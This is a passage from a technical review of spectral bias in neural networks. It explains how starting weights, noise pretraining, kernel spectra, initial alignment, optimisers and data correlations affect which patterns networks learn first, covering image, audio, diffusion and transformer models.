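J₁ is a Bessel function, one of a standard family of curves. It appears because sin(c·sin(kx)) equals 2J₁(c)·sin(kx) plus weaker waves at frequencies 3k, 5k and so on. A starting wave of height 0.4 requires J₁(c) = 0.2, so c ≈ 0.41. The unwanted wave at frequency 3k then has a height of about 0.003, less than 1% of the wanted one, so training starts from an approximate copy of the target.

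Alsakabi and colleagues report that JA-SIREN averaged 67.18 dB on the Kodak photographs, compared with 45.88 dB for FM-FINER, the next-best design. They also fitted one photograph 100 times with each design. The scores of the randomly initialised networks varied by 0.61 to 2.46 dB, while JA-SIREN's score was the same every time. On five-second sound clips, JA-SIREN's mean squared error was a quarter lower than FM-FINER's, a gain of only about 1.2 dB.

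The result on photographs needs confirmation. A score of 67 dB corresponds to an error of about a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. The paper does not give the image size, but if the Kodak photographs were used at their original 768 by 512 pixels, a network with two layers of 512 units would have fewer than one weight for every four colour values, and such accuracy would be remarkable. SIREN reached only 28.00 dB in the same comparison, whereas the SIREN that McGinnis and colleagues trained with Adam reached 39.33 dB, although the two networks may have differed in size. The paper also reports no test of the chosen frequencies with random second-layer weights, which would show whether copying the heights matters.

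Both WINNER and JA-SIREN require a known target, so they can be used to store a recording but not directly to recover a clean picture from a noisy one or to solve an equation. In their denoising tests, Chandravamsi's team had to search for the noise scales instead of calculating them.

### A start that fits everything also fits noise

Making all patterns easier to learn also avoids the need for a known target. Vyas, Kayabasi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Noise Pretraining for Implicit Neural Representations*. They trained a six-layer sine network for 5,000 steps to reproduce ten images of random noise at once, with a separate last layer for each image. They then replaced those last layers with a single new random one and trained the network on a real picture for 2,000 steps.

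They compared several kinds of noise. In uniform and Gaussian noise, every pixel is independent of its neighbours, while the strength of 1/f noise falls with frequency, as it does in photographs. They also pretrained networks on real faces with an existing method, Strainer. For the denoising test, they added simulated camera noise to a face, trained on the noisy picture, and compared the output with the clean one. The table gives the average PSNR on faces in decibels. The denoising scores come from early in training, before the networks fitted more of the noise.

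| Start | Fitting | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SIREN | 44.9 | 28.3 |
| Pretrained on faces | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Pretrained on 1/f noise | 56.4 | 27.6 |
| Pretrained on Gaussian noise | 80.0 | 23.8 |
| Pretrained on uniform noise | 85.7 | 23.0 |

Pretraining on uniform noise improved fitting by about 41 dB and made the reconstruction practically exact. The images were small, 178 by 178 pixels, and the network had nearly three weights for every colour value. But the same start lowered the denoising score by 5.3 dB, more than tripling the squared error.

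The tangent kernel gives a reason to expect this conflict. A network can remove noise only if it learns the picture faster than the noise. Suppose a picture has 100 units of energy, all in a tenth of the modes, and the noise has 10 units spread evenly over all modes. If training fits that tenth first and then stops, the output contains the whole picture and only 1 unit of noise. If all modes are learned at the same rate, the picture and the noise grow together, and the error even at the best stopping point is about 9.1 units, hardly better than the 10 units in the noisy picture.

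Vyas and colleagues examined the kernels and found that the fastest modes of the network pretrained on uniform noise had no visible structure, but held more of a face's energy than the fastest modes of the other networks. This helps explain the rapid fitting. Vyas and colleagues don't report how much of the noise those modes held, which one would also need to know to explain the poor denoising.

The same trade-off occurs with audio. Chandravamsi and colleagues scaled the first layer a hundredfold to help SIREN and similar designs fit recordings, but this scaling consistently made those designs worse at removing noise. This resembles the drop in test accuracy that Ramasinghe and colleagues found when classifiers started from high frequencies. A forecast that a network will fit a target easily is therefore favourable only if the target contains nothing the network should leave out, such as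 noise.

Vyas and colleagues recommend 1/f noise as a compromise. Pretraining on it gave nearly the same results as pretraining on real faces, needed no photographs, and was only 0.7 dB worse at denoising than an ordinary SIREN.

The conflict between fitting and denoising was weaker on ten video clips, probably because these networks were too small to fit most of the clips closely, let alone the noise in them. Uniform noise raised the average fitting score from 29.5 to 30.9 dB and the denoising score from 27.0 to 27.6 dB, while 1/f noise raised them to 31.1 and 28.0 dB. Denoising became worse on only two clips, of a spinning coin and a dancer, which were the two that the ordinary network had fitted best.

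## Extending the forecast to classifiers and other tasks with many inputs

The grid method works for a network that stores one picture, but a network that classifies pictures has too many inputs. A CIFAR10 classifier has 3,072, one for each colour value in a 32 by 32 pixel photograph. A grid with just two points per input would have 2³⁰⁷² points, or about 10⁹²⁵, and still could not measure any wave faster than one cycle. ImageNet photographs have 150,528 colour values at a common size of 224 by 224 pixels.

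Sampling can still estimate the strength of any single wave, because that strength is an average over inputs. But there are far too many possible waves to test them all. Researchers have instead measured the network's output along lines through the space of images, or tested it for one pattern, such as the target.

### Following the output along a line

In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured frequency by blending pairs of photographs. They moved from one photograph to the other in 50 to 100 equal steps, recorded the network's probability for each class at every step, and took the discrete Fourier transform of these probabilities. They then calculated the share of the total magnitude above a fixed frequency. For CIFAR10 they used 2,000 pairs of photographs from the same class and 9,000 pairs from different classes.

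As training proceeded, the share of high frequencies fell along lines between images of the same class and rose along lines between images of different classes. Among the six CIFAR10 networks, the more accurate ones had a larger gap between these two shares, and training on more images also widened the gap. The gap also grew during training on ImageNet, although in some designs the share of high frequencies rose within classes too, but more slowly than between them. A good classifier is apparently smooth within a class and changes sharply between classes, so a single average frequency would miss much of what it has learned.

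The gap may partly be an artefact of the same edge effect that occurs on a grid. The network's output probabilities differ at the two ends of a line between classes, and this jump grows as the network becomes more confident. A line can also start at a single photograph and run in a chosen direction, which shows how the output varies near that photograph but not how it changes between classes.

In a second experiment, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues added a wave to the training labels, so that the probability of the correct class rose and fell with the overall size of the pixel values. The networks fitted slow waves almost immediately but did not fit the fastest ones within 250 epochs. Wider networks fitted a given wave more easily. When the wave followed a striped pattern of pixels, the networks fitted it most easily for broad stripes, which are also the strongest patterns in natural photographs.

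Both experiments found spectral bias in large classifiers, but neither tested a forecast, because the team did not compare untrained outputs with what the same networks later learned. A simple test would be to measure the output frequency of several untrained classifiers along the same lines in input space, rank the classifiers by frequency, and compare that ranking with their ranking after training.

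A later experiment suggests that this ranking would miss some of the differences. In *Frequency Regularization*, Lu (2025) trained a standard classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR10 with and without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The high-frequency energy in the network's filters grew to 5.5 times its starting value without weight decay and 2.4 times with it. Test accuracy was 92.0% without weight decay and 94.5% with it. Weight decay acts only during training, so measuring the untrained network would not reveal this difference. However, Lu measured the filters, not how quickly the network's output changes with its input.

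### Replacing frequency by degree

For inputs that are each +1 or −1, degree (the number of inputs multiplied together) takes the place of frequency, as in Yang and Salman's comparison of the two kernels. Any function f of n such inputs is a sum of products of inputs:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) · ∏_{i∈S} xᵢ

Here S runs over all subsets of the inputs. If f is always +1 or −1, the squares of the coefficients f̂(S) add up to 1, so each square is a share of the function's energy.

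With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ coefficients, but we can estimate their average degree by choosing random inputs, flipping each of the n values one at a time, and counting how many flips change the answer. The average count is the function's average sensitivity. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) gives the identity that equates it with the average degree. Flipping one value reverses the sign of exactly the products that contain it, so a product of degree k contributes k times its energy. Average sensitivity is therefore the counterpart of the spectral centroid, with the constant term included.

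For 100 inputs, average sensitivity is 1 for a rule that copies one input, about 8 for a majority vote and 100 for the parity of all the inputs. An untrained network's output is rarely exactly +1 or −1, so its average sensitivity is the average of the squared changes in output, divided by 4 and then by the mean squared output.

### Initial alignment

Average sensitivity describes the network without reference to a target. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, proposed a measure that compares the two directly. For a target f and a network whose neuron j has output hⱼ(x), initial alignment is

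max over j of: average over random starts of [average over x of f(x) · hⱼ(x)]²

The inner average is the same calculation as for the strength of a wave, with the target in place of the wave. To estimate it from a set of labelled examples:

1. Write the two possible labels as +1 and −1.
2. Draw random starting weights and compute every neuron's output on every example.
3. For each neuron, multiply each output by the example's label, average the products over all examples, and square the result.
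4. Repeat with new starting weights and average the squares for each neuron.
5. Take the largest of these averages.

The estimate needs no grid or formula for the target. However, a finite set of examples produces some correlation by chance, which limits how small an alignment the estimate can detect. With M examples, unrelated labels give a value of about the neuron's mean squared output divided by M. Shuffling the labels and repeating the calculation measures this chance value. The definition also doesn't divide by the size of the neuron's output, so doubling the output quadruples the alignment. Comparing targets on one network is therefore safer than comparing networks.

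Alignment is closely related to the tangent kernel. If training changes only the last layer, the target's average learning rate is the sum of the squared correlations between the target and each neuron in the last hidden layer. Alignment is therefore the same kind of forecast as those for waves, but applied to the whole target at once.

### Parity of two inputs and parity of six

Suppose the target is the product of k of the n inputs, which is positive when an even number of those k inputs are −1 and negative when an odd number are. Suppose also that a ReLU neuron's weights and bias are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/n.

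The other n − k inputs add a roughly normal random amount to the neuron's sum, and averaging over this amount turns the ReLU into a smooth curve. We can expand the curve in powers of w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ, multiply by x₁x₂…xₖ and average over all inputs. A term survives only if it contains every one of the k inputs an odd number of times, so the first that can survive has power k:

average of f(x) · h(x) ≈ cₖ · w₁w₂…wₖ

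Here cₖ is the kth derivative of the smoothed ReLU at zero. Each squared weight averages 1/n, so the alignment is about cₖ² · n⁻ᵏ. For even k the constant isn't zero: c₂ is about 0.40 and c₆ about 1.20. With 100 inputs this gives:

| | Parity of 2 inputs | Parity of 6 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| n⁻ᵏ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹² |
| Initial alignment | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Typical correlation with one neuron | 0.004 | 0.0000012 |
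| Examples at which chance correlation equals the alignment | 31,000 | 350 billion |

If only the last layer of a very wide network is trainable, the parity of six inputs takes about 11 million times as many steps to learn as the parity of two. Training all layers can reduce the number of steps, but the task remains hard. According to results cited in Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), *Learning High-Degree Parities*, gradient descent on standard two-layer networks can learn the parity of k out of n inputs from roughly n to the power k − 1 examples. With n = 100, that is about 100 examples for the parity of two and 10 billion for the parity of six.

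When k is odd and at least 3, cₖ is zero, so the ReLU neuron correlates with the target only through its bias. The alignment then shrinks as n⁻ᵏ⁻¹. Similarly, on the circle, ReLU networks without bias terms could not learn odd frequencies of 3 or more.

### What negligible alignment rules out

The 2022 paper's theorem applies when the alignment between a target and a single neuron is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than every power of 1/n as the number of inputs, n, grows. The neuron must have a suitable activation, such as ReLU, and normally distributed starting weights. Under these conditions, no fully connected network of polynomial size, starting from independent random weights, can learn an enlarged version of the target in a polynomial number of steps of noisy gradient descent. The correlation between the trained network's answers and the target stays negligible.

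The enlarged version adds irrelevant inputs to the same rule, for a total of n^(1 + ε) inputs, where ε can be any positive number. With n = 100 and ε = 0.5, there are 1,000 inputs, 900 of them irrelevant. Noisy gradient descent adds a small random amount to every gradient and caps very large ones, so extremely faint signals are lost.

The proof splits the target into products of inputs. Each neuron's weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so the cross terms between different products cancel on average. The target's alignment is therefore the sum of the products' alignments, weighted by their shares of the target's energy. Abbe and colleagues show that a product of fixed degree k has an alignment of at least order n⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which isn't negligible, so a target with negligible alignment must have almost no energy at any fixed degree.

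The second half of the proof uses the symmetry of the starting rule, which treats all inputs alike. A network that could learn the enlarged target could therefore learn it equally well with the inputs in any other order. Two reordered copies of a high-degree target are nearly uncorrelated. In the example with 1,000 inputs, fewer than one in a million random reorderings keep a given set of six relevant inputs among the 100 relevant positions. An earlier theorem by Abbe and Sandon completes the proof. When the possible targets are nearly uncorrelated, the gradients are almost the same whichever target is correct, and the noise hides the small differences.

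The theorem applies only to fully connected networks whose inputs are uniformly random values of +1 and −1. It gives only a necessary condition, so a sizeable alignment doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the target well. The theorem also depends on the noise, since specially built networks can learn parities by gradient descent with small batches and precise gradients.

It is also not very informative about particular sizes. Leaving aside an unspecified constant, for the parity of six with n = 100 and ε = 0.5, the paper's formula limits the final correlation to about 0.15 times a factor that grows with the number of steps and the size of the network. In an ordinary training run that factor is far larger than 7, so the limit is above 1, which a correlation can't exceed anyway.

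### Tests on votes, parities and photographs

Abbe and colleagues estimated alignment for three rules with 100 inputs, then trained a two-layer ReLU network on each for 100 epochs. The rules were a majority vote, the parity of three inputs, and a "staircase", the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on up to nine inputs. The parity and the staircase had about a twentieth of the majority vote's alignment, and the network generalised poorly on both.

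The order fits the theory, but the measured ratio for the parity doesn't. By the calculation above, the parity's alignment should be about a millionth of the majority vote's, so the measured value was probably mostly chance correlation from a limited sample. The theorem also doesn't explain the failures, because neither rule has negligible alignment. A longer training run might have succeeded.

They also tested a small convolutional network on three pairs of CIFAR10 classes: cats and dogs, birds and deer, and frogs and trucks. Tasks that differed greatly in alignment also differed greatly in accuracy after training. This is encouraging because the theorem covers neither photographs nor convolutional networks. But with only three tasks, a random ranking would match the ranking by accuracy one time in six.

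### The same size of weights, different results

The theorem can't cover the parity of all n inputs, because reordering the inputs leaves this function unchanged. In 2024, three of the four original authors and Kougang-Yombi showed that whether a network learns this parity depends on the exact distribution of its starting weights. A two-layer ReLU network whose first-layer weights start at +1 or −1 at random can learn it perfectly in a polynomial number of steps. With normally distributed weights, the network does essentially no better than guessing unless its width or the number of training steps grows exponentially.

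If every weight is +1 or −1, a neuron's sum equals n − 2m, where n is the number of inputs and m is the number whose sign differs from their weight's. Whether m is even or odd determines the parity of the inputs, up to a sign that is fixed for each neuron. Each neuron's sum therefore encodes the parity, and normally distributed weights destroy this encoding.

In an experiment with 50 inputs, Abbe and colleagues (2024) added normal noise to the ±1 weights and trained a network with three hidden layers. Some learning still occurred when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2, but accuracy fell as the noise increased. With more inputs, even this much noise prevented learning. Learning also failed with weights drawn at random from −2, −1, 1 and 2.

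Gradient alignment replaces initial alignment. It is the squared length of the difference between the average gradient on the target and the average gradient on random labels, averaged over starting weights. For squared error and a target of ±1 labels, it equals the average learning rate that the full tangent kernel gives for the target.

If the gradient alignment is small and stays small under random changes to the weights, the network cannot learn the task. This holds for any distribution of inputs and any network with a linear output layer, so in principle it applies to photographs and convolutional networks. But so far the proof covers only a loss that rewards the product of output and label, and classifiers rarely use that loss.

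### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to estimate clean pictures from copies with added noise. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) shows that low frequencies appear first during generation, but which frequencies the model learns first during training is a separate question.

Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, calculated the order of learning for a model that removes noise with a single matrix of weights. The relevant patterns are the main directions in which the training pictures vary. For a direction with variance λ and added noise of variance σ², the error in the weights shrinks as

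exp(−2ητ(σ² + λ))

where η is the step size and τ the training time. Directions that vary much more than the noise are learned at a speed proportional to λ, while those far below the noise all share the same slow speed. Generation passes through many noise levels, from strong noise to almost none. Over the whole process, the time for the generated pictures to acquire the correct variance in a direction is roughly proportional to 1/λ. In photographs the broad, low-frequency patterns vary most, so the model learns them first.

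Wang and Pehlevan then trained nonlinear networks and measured the exponent with which learning time grew as a power of 1/λ. The faces were 32 by 32 pixel photographs.

| Network and data | Measured power | Relative learning time at a hundredth of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1 | 100 |
| Fully connected, artificial data with 256 dimensions | 1.08 | 145 |
| Fully connected, faces, variance rising to its target | 0.48 | 9 |
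| Fully connected, faces, variance falling to its target | 0.35 | 5 |
| Convolutional, faces | about 0 | about 1 |

The theory predicts the order of learning well for fully connected networks but exaggerates the differences in learning speed on real images. It fails almost completely for the convolutional network. Early in training, this network generated small coherent patches instead of blurred faces, and variance rose at the same time in all the patterns where it had to increase. Wang and Pehlevan attribute this to the small filters, each of which affects many frequencies at once. Convolutional networks with 4 channels learned in a clearer order than those with 128, which learned nearly everything at the same time.

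This forecast comes from the training pictures, not the untrained network, but the untrained output determines whether the variance in each direction has to rise or fall. Wang and Pehlevan left out about 100 directions whose initial variance was already between half and twice the correct value, because the learning times for those directions were unreliable.

Changing the added noise, like changing the network's design, can change the order in which patterns are learned. *Learning What Matters* (2025) changes how the noise is distributed across frequencies, which changes which patterns the model learns best. Errors can also remain after training. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* reports that a fully trained generator of a related kind produced pictures with 20% too much strength at low and middle frequencies.

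### Language models

No published study appears to have measured the output spectrum of an untrained large language model and checked it against what the model later learned. Teney and colleagues experimented with random GPT-2 networks but did not train them. Text has no natural grid of inputs, so such a test would probably have to use sensitivity or degree instead of ordinary frequency.

The nearest test of this kind uses small transformers that read strings of zeros and ones. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that for long enough strings, a transformer with random weights almost certainly has some strings on which flipping any single bit hardly changes the output. They conclude that transformers can't learn rules that have no such strings. One example is the parity of all the bits, which transformers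 fail to learn in practice. In their experiments, the bias towards low sensitivity to single-bit flips persisted after training, and transformers reliably learned the majority vote, which has many such strings.

But the same argument excludes a rule that copies the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the answer. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) notes that transformers are good at learning rules that depend on only a few bits. A theorem about arbitrarily long strings can therefore give the wrong forecast for strings of the lengths people use.

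A bias toward low sensitivity can also mislead a transformer when its inputs contain errors. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained transformers on noisy bits and tested whether they recovered the rule for clean bits. Across 3,200 random rules, the transformers tended to do worse the more the true rule's sensitivity exceeded that of the best guess from noisy bits. This comparison uses properties of the target rules, not of individual untrained networks.

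Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that language models retain some of the bias in their untrained outputs after training. They gave 10,000 random sequences to an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights. In one case, it chose the same token, out of about 50,000, as the most likely continuation for 10.2% of the sequences. The favoured token depended on the random starting weights, and the effect was far weaker in a small model of the LLaMA-2 design. Enough of the bias survived training for them to identify which starting weights a model came from. They did not test whether the bias predicts which texts or tasks the model learns.

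Haris and colleagues estimated that in trained GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma models, at most about 2% of the output's energy lies at degree 15 or above for texts of 256 tokens. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds recurring patterns in the weight matrices of trained GPT-2-style models and uses them to set the starting weights of new ones. A direct test would measure the sensitivity of untrained models with different starting rules on the same texts, then train them all on the same data.

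## When training overturns the initial forecast

A forecast from the initial tangent kernel holds only in lazy training, where the kernel barely changes. In rich training, or feature learning, the hidden layers learn to compute different functions of the input. This changes the kernel, so the network may quickly learn something it would have learned slowly under the initial kernel. *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* notes that realistic models are usually not in the lazy regime.

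### How a slow mode becomes fast

Suppose a network is a sum of waves, and the height of each wave is the product of two weights, a and b, that start out equal. If the waves have a mean square of 1, the eigenvalue for each wave is a² + b². A wave with a = b = 0.1 has height 0.01 and eigenvalue 0.02. When its height reaches 1, its eigenvalue is 2, a hundred times as large.

The table compares the forecast from the initial kernel with the exact solution. Each time is the number of steps until the error falls to 5% of its starting value, multiplied by the step size.

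| Wave | Starting height | Target height | Forecast time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.01 | 1 | 150 | 3.8 |
| Fast | 0.0001 | 1 | 15,000 | 6.1 |
| Fast, with a taller target | 0.0001 | 4 | 15,000 | 1.7 |

The initial kernel implies that the fast wave takes 100 times as long to learn as the slow one, but it actually takes only 1.6 times as long. If the fast wave's target is four times as tall, the network learns it first, reversing the predicted order. Under a fixed kernel, the target's height has no effect on the learning time. The effect is usually less dramatic in real networks. The ReLU network that Rahaman and colleagues trained still learned the slow waves first when the fast ones were up to ten times as tall.

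Training can also align hidden units with the input directions that affect the target. *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network* (Mainali, 2026) explains a model by Rubin and collaborators in which the target depends on a single direction in the input space. The hidden weights start with no preferred direction, and some then align with the one that matters. The target has an easy linear part and a harder cubic part, and learning the linear part helps the network learn the cubic part.

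This help can be large. For normally distributed inputs, a neuron's correlation with the cubic part is proportional to the cube of its overlap with the useful direction (the cosine of the angle between them). With 100 inputs, a random neuron typically has an overlap of about 0.1, whose cube is 0.001. If learning the linear part raises the overlap to 0.8, the cube becomes 0.512. The neuron's contribution to the learning rate depends on the square of the correlation, so it grows about 260,000-fold. Mainali's account describes the final distribution of weights, so it doesn't give the number of training steps a neuron needs to turn toward the useful direction.

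*Feature Learning Dynamics Under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task* (2024) describes such a change in networks learning the parity of a few relevant inputs. At first the networks fitted their training data but failed on new data, and the kernel's eigenvectors didn't match the relevant inputs. The leading eigenvectors later concentrated on those inputs, just as accuracy on new data began to rise. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

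To find out whether a kernel forecast still applies, one can recompute the kernel during a short training run:

1. Compute the matrix H₀ from the starting weights on a fixed sample of inputs.
2. Train briefly with the intended optimiser and settings, then compute H₁ on the same inputs.
3. Multiply the matching entries of H₀ and H₁, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. A result of 1 means that only the kernel's overall size has changed.
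4. Let r be the list of remaining errors, and compare rᵀH₀r/rᵀr with rᵀH₁r/rᵀr. If the second is much larger, the network now learns the rest of the target faster than the initial kernel implied.
5. Repeat after two, four and eight times as many steps.

Step 4 can also reveal a shrinking kernel, as in a spectral bottleneck. Repeating this step matters because the parity networks changed their leading modes only after they had overfitted, so a single early check would have missed the change.

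### The same initial spectrum, different loss curves

These checks are still needed even with more complete information about the start. In October 2026, Yang proved in *Spectral Indistinguishability and Learning-Curve Identifiability in Quadratic Networks* that the initial spectrum isn't enough to predict learning, even for a simple network. Each hidden unit in this network squares a weighted sum of the inputs, so the output is a quadratic function of the inputs. We can describe this function by a symmetric matrix M whose entry in row i and column j multiplies xᵢxⱼ. The target contains only squares of single inputs, so its matrix is diagonal.

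Yang constructed two input distributions in which each input and each pair of inputs follows a standard normal distribution. The two distributions differ only in how three or more inputs vary together. Their initial kernels have identical eigenvalues, and the target and the starting error are spread over the modes in the same way. A kernel forecast would therefore give the same loss curve for both distributions, but for suitable targets the actual curves differ.

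The initial forecast leaves out how modes combine once the kernel starts to change. Training multiplies M by the current error matrix, so interactions between inputs 1 and 2 and between inputs 2 and 3 together produce one between inputs 1 and 3. This new interaction reinforces or opposes any existing one between inputs 1 and 3, depending on the signs of all three interactions.

In Yang's construction, the spectral data of the two distributions match because they depend on the lengths of matrices and the angles between them. The loss curve also depends on matrix products, which differ. For example, let B be a 3 by 3 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. Reversing the sign of the interaction between inputs 1 and 3 leaves the sum of the squared entries at 6 but changes the sum of the diagonal entries of B³ from 6 to −6. Each distribution in the construction has one loop with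 a positive product of signs and one with a negative product, and the loop that is positive in one distribution is negative in the other. The smallest version of the construction needs eight inputs.

The difference in loss is small. Its maximum during training is proportional to εʳ, where ε measures how far the inputs depart from a joint normal distribution and r is the number of inputs in each loop. With ε = 0.1, εʳ is 0.001 for loops of three inputs and 0.000001 for loops of six, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the construction. Yang also found a family of targets for which the difference does not approach zero as ε does, but the size of the target and the starting loss then grow without limit.

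This failure occurs in the last step of the kernel forecast, which uses only the eigenvalues and the starting amount of each mode, although the gradients contain more information. Yang's check computes the gradient for the same input and label at two different starting points and subtracts one gradient from the other, which cancels the label. Averaging these differences over many inputs shows which distribution they came from. The number of inputs needed grows as 1/ε², while the number of noisy loss readings needed for the same decision grows as 1/ε²ʳ. The check can only decide between two distributions that are already known.

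The result refutes the general claim that the initial spectrum determines the loss curve, but it gives little reason to expect large errors in practice. It applies to specially constructed distributions and exact training dynamics, averaged over all possible inputs. Yang makes no claim about natural data or ordinary deep networks.

### Where the strongest starting frequency wins

In another network with squared activations, the initial weights do determine what each neuron learns. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into a third, such as the hours on a clock under addition, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network trains on every pair and its answer.

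Each neuron has three lists of weights, one for each of the two elements and one for the answer. On the clock, each list has one number per hour, so we can take its Fourier transform. He et al. proved that every neuron converges to a single frequency, except from a set of random starts with probability zero. The same holds for any finite group, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies. If the order of the two elements doesn't matter, as on the clock, a neuron almost surely converges to the frequency that was dominant in it at the start, while the others shrink exponentially.

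A simplified calculation shows why a small lead is enough for one frequency to take over. Each list's component at a given frequency grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two lists' components. If all three components have the same size u, u grows at the rate u². Two frequencies that start at 0.11 and 0.10 reach 11 and 1 after 9 units of time, so a 10% lead grows to a factor of 11. He and colleagues keep the length of each list fixed, so the weaker frequency has to shrink as the stronger one grows.

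Predicting which frequency will dominate each neuron requires the Fourier transform of that neuron's starting weights. The spectrum of the whole network doesn't show this, because random initialization isn't biased toward any frequency, so across many neurons the dominant frequencies are spread evenly over all the non-constant ones. Comparing each neuron's strongest starting frequency with the one that remains after training tests the forecast.

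The result describes which frequency each neuron ends up with, whereas Yang studied the loss curve. The analysis assumes that the network's outputs are small early in training. Because the network trains on the whole table, the theorem doesn't cover generalisation to unseen pairs.

### Kernel modes in modular arithmetic

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) computed the tangent kernel from the trained weights of a small network that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock. The kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first few modes, and those modes matched the Fourier waves that the network used to add. Changes in the eigenvalues during training could also indicate when grokking occurred.

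The 2026 conference version of *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* added a one-layer transformer and Gemma-3-270M, a small language model. The transformer's leading modes also matched its Fourier waves, but the frequencies depended on the random seed, so no one could have predicted them from the task and the network's design alone. The random initial weights are a plausible cause of the difference, as in the networks of He and colleagues, although the seed can also affect other parts of training.

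On 25 November 2026, Jennifer Lin announced that this research programme was giving lower priority to finding features with the kernel. Lin's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an attempt to test whether two observations from modular arithmetic hold more generally: a gap opens in the eigenvalues after the network has learned its features, and the eigenvectors rotate towards those features. Lin still calls the original match striking, but the programme's decision is a reason for caution about using kernel modes to identify features in larger networks.

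Even in modular arithmetic, the match holds for a network that has already learned. The rotation matters more for forecasting because it makes the initial modes the wrong ones to use later in training. Recomputing the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues would reveal this.

### Optimisers that rescale the gradient

A forecast can also fail while the kernel is still fixed, because the optimiser changes how fast each mode shrinks. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, worked this out for two methods that use the curvature of the loss. The Levenberg–Marquardt method changes a mode's learning rate from its eigenvalue λ to λ/(μ + λ), where μ is a setting that limits the correction. The Gauss–Newton method gives every mode the same rate, except that modes with eigenvalues below a cut-off don't learn at all. For two modes with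 eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, the rates are:

| Method | First mode | Second mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Levenberg–Marquardt, μ = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gauss–Newton | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Jiang and colleagues trained a two-layer network of width 80 on a sum of three waves, sampled at 100 points. With Gauss–Newton, the errors at the first ten frequencies fell at nearly the same rate. This advantage ended when the network entered the rich regime, where the formulas no longer apply.

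Learning all modes faster didn't improve generalisation. On modular addition, a transformer trained with a version of Gauss–Newton reached 45% accuracy on unseen pairs, compared with 100% for Adam. Jiang and colleagues suggest that curvature methods keep a network close to the lazy regime. Switching to Adam produced full generalisation.

Adam also changes the rates. Heinlein and Taraz (2026), in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, measured the effect in networks that predict how a water wave will look after a fixed time. They split the solutions into the main patterns of variation in the training examples, ordered from strongest to weakest. Plain gradient descent substantially improved predictions for only about the first ten patterns, while Adam did so for about 30. Gradient descent predicted the weakest patterns so poorly that leaving them out would have been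 more accurate.

They also found that reducing the error in one pattern can disturb the others, because all the patterns share the same weights. This effect is weaker in wider networks. When the kernel is fixed, the network learns the kernel's modes independently, but patterns taken from the data may not be modes of the kernel, so forecasting each one separately can fail.

For both kinds of optimiser, the error lies in using ηλ as the learning rate in the last step of the kernel forecast. With Levenberg–Marquardt or Gauss–Newton, one can substitute the corrected rate. With Adam, one can run a few hundred steps, record the factor sᵢ by which Adam scales the step of each weight, and recompute the kernel as

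K(x, x′) = Σᵢ sᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ · ∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ

This estimate is only local because it leaves out Adam's momentum and the factors keep changing. A simpler check is to track the errors of a few modes over the same steps and compare their rates of decrease with the forecast.

### Curved and correlated data

The shape of the data can also mislead a forecast, as the flower-shaped curves of Rahaman and colleagues illustrate.

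Suppose the inputs lie on a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals, and the target is high at the tip of each petal and low in each notch. The target completes 20 cycles along the curve, but in the plane it depends only on the distance from the centre and varies slowly. The network receives coordinates in the plane, so someone who measured the target's spectrum along the curve would wrongly expect it to be hard to learn. Computing the kernel at the actual inputs, and then the target's average learning rate, would reveal the mistake.

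Correlated inputs can have the opposite effect. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) places an adjustable curve on each connection instead of using a fixed activation. Theory suggests that these networks have little spectral bias, but it assumes statistically independent inputs. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (Zeng, Wang and Wang, April 2026) examines networks that predict the next value of a series from its most recent values, which tend to be similar.

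In this analysis, the ratio of the fastest to the slowest learning rate is at least half the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation matrix. For three consecutive values of a simple series, the eigenvalue ratio is 1.3 when neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.1, and 17 when it is 0.8. Strongly correlated neighbours differ little, so the network learns slowly how the target depends on their differences. The bound is approximate because it assumes that the correlation between two inputs carries over unchanged to the curves applied to them.

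Zeng and colleagues trained KANs on artificial series whose targets combined one slow wave and two faster ones. As the inputs became more correlated, the networks recovered the faster waves less accurately. Applying a discrete cosine transform to the inputs, which greatly reduces their correlations, cut the test error about tenfold in the simplest setting and made it nearly independent of the original correlation.

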